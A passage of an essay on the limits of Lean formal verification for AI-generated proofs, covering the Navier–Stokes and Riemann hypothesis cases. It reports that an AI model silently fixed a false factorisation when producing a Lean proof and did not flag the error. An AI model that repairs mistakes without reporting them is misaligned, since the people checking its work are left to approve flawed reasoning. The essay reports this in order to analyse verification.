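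The check also depends on someone reading the Lean statement. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might have assumed so. Most of the judgments discussed so far, such as whether a surgeon should have operated, can't be stated in Lean.

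#### Whether the prose is right too

A certified theorem can still come with a wrong explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an AI model a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who treated the Lean code as a check on the written argument would have approved a false argument.

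OpenAI published a prose proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and so proves something weaker. A bound on the effect of pressure and the argument for it also differ. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof therefore does not show that the prose proof is right, though they do not say that the prose proof is wrong.

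A certificate is weaker evidence that the prose is sound if flawed prose often gets one, just as a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning if flawed reasoning often produces one. If the translator repairs mistakes without reporting them, a flawed argument for a true theorem will often lead to a valid Lean proof, which is conclusive evidence for the theorem but only weak evidence for the explanation.

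The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no readable explanation at first. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released only the code and said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein then wrote a 265-page working guide with help from three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the guide a draft. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright. The Lean code does not show how Claude found the proof, and even a finished guide would not.

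To check such a guide with Lean, someone would have to translate each definition and step and confirm that the translation matches the original. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That would rule out a program that works for all texts, but a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart, which is how Bastounis and colleagues found the extra derivative. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes another approach, using Lean to train models that check the steps of written proofs.
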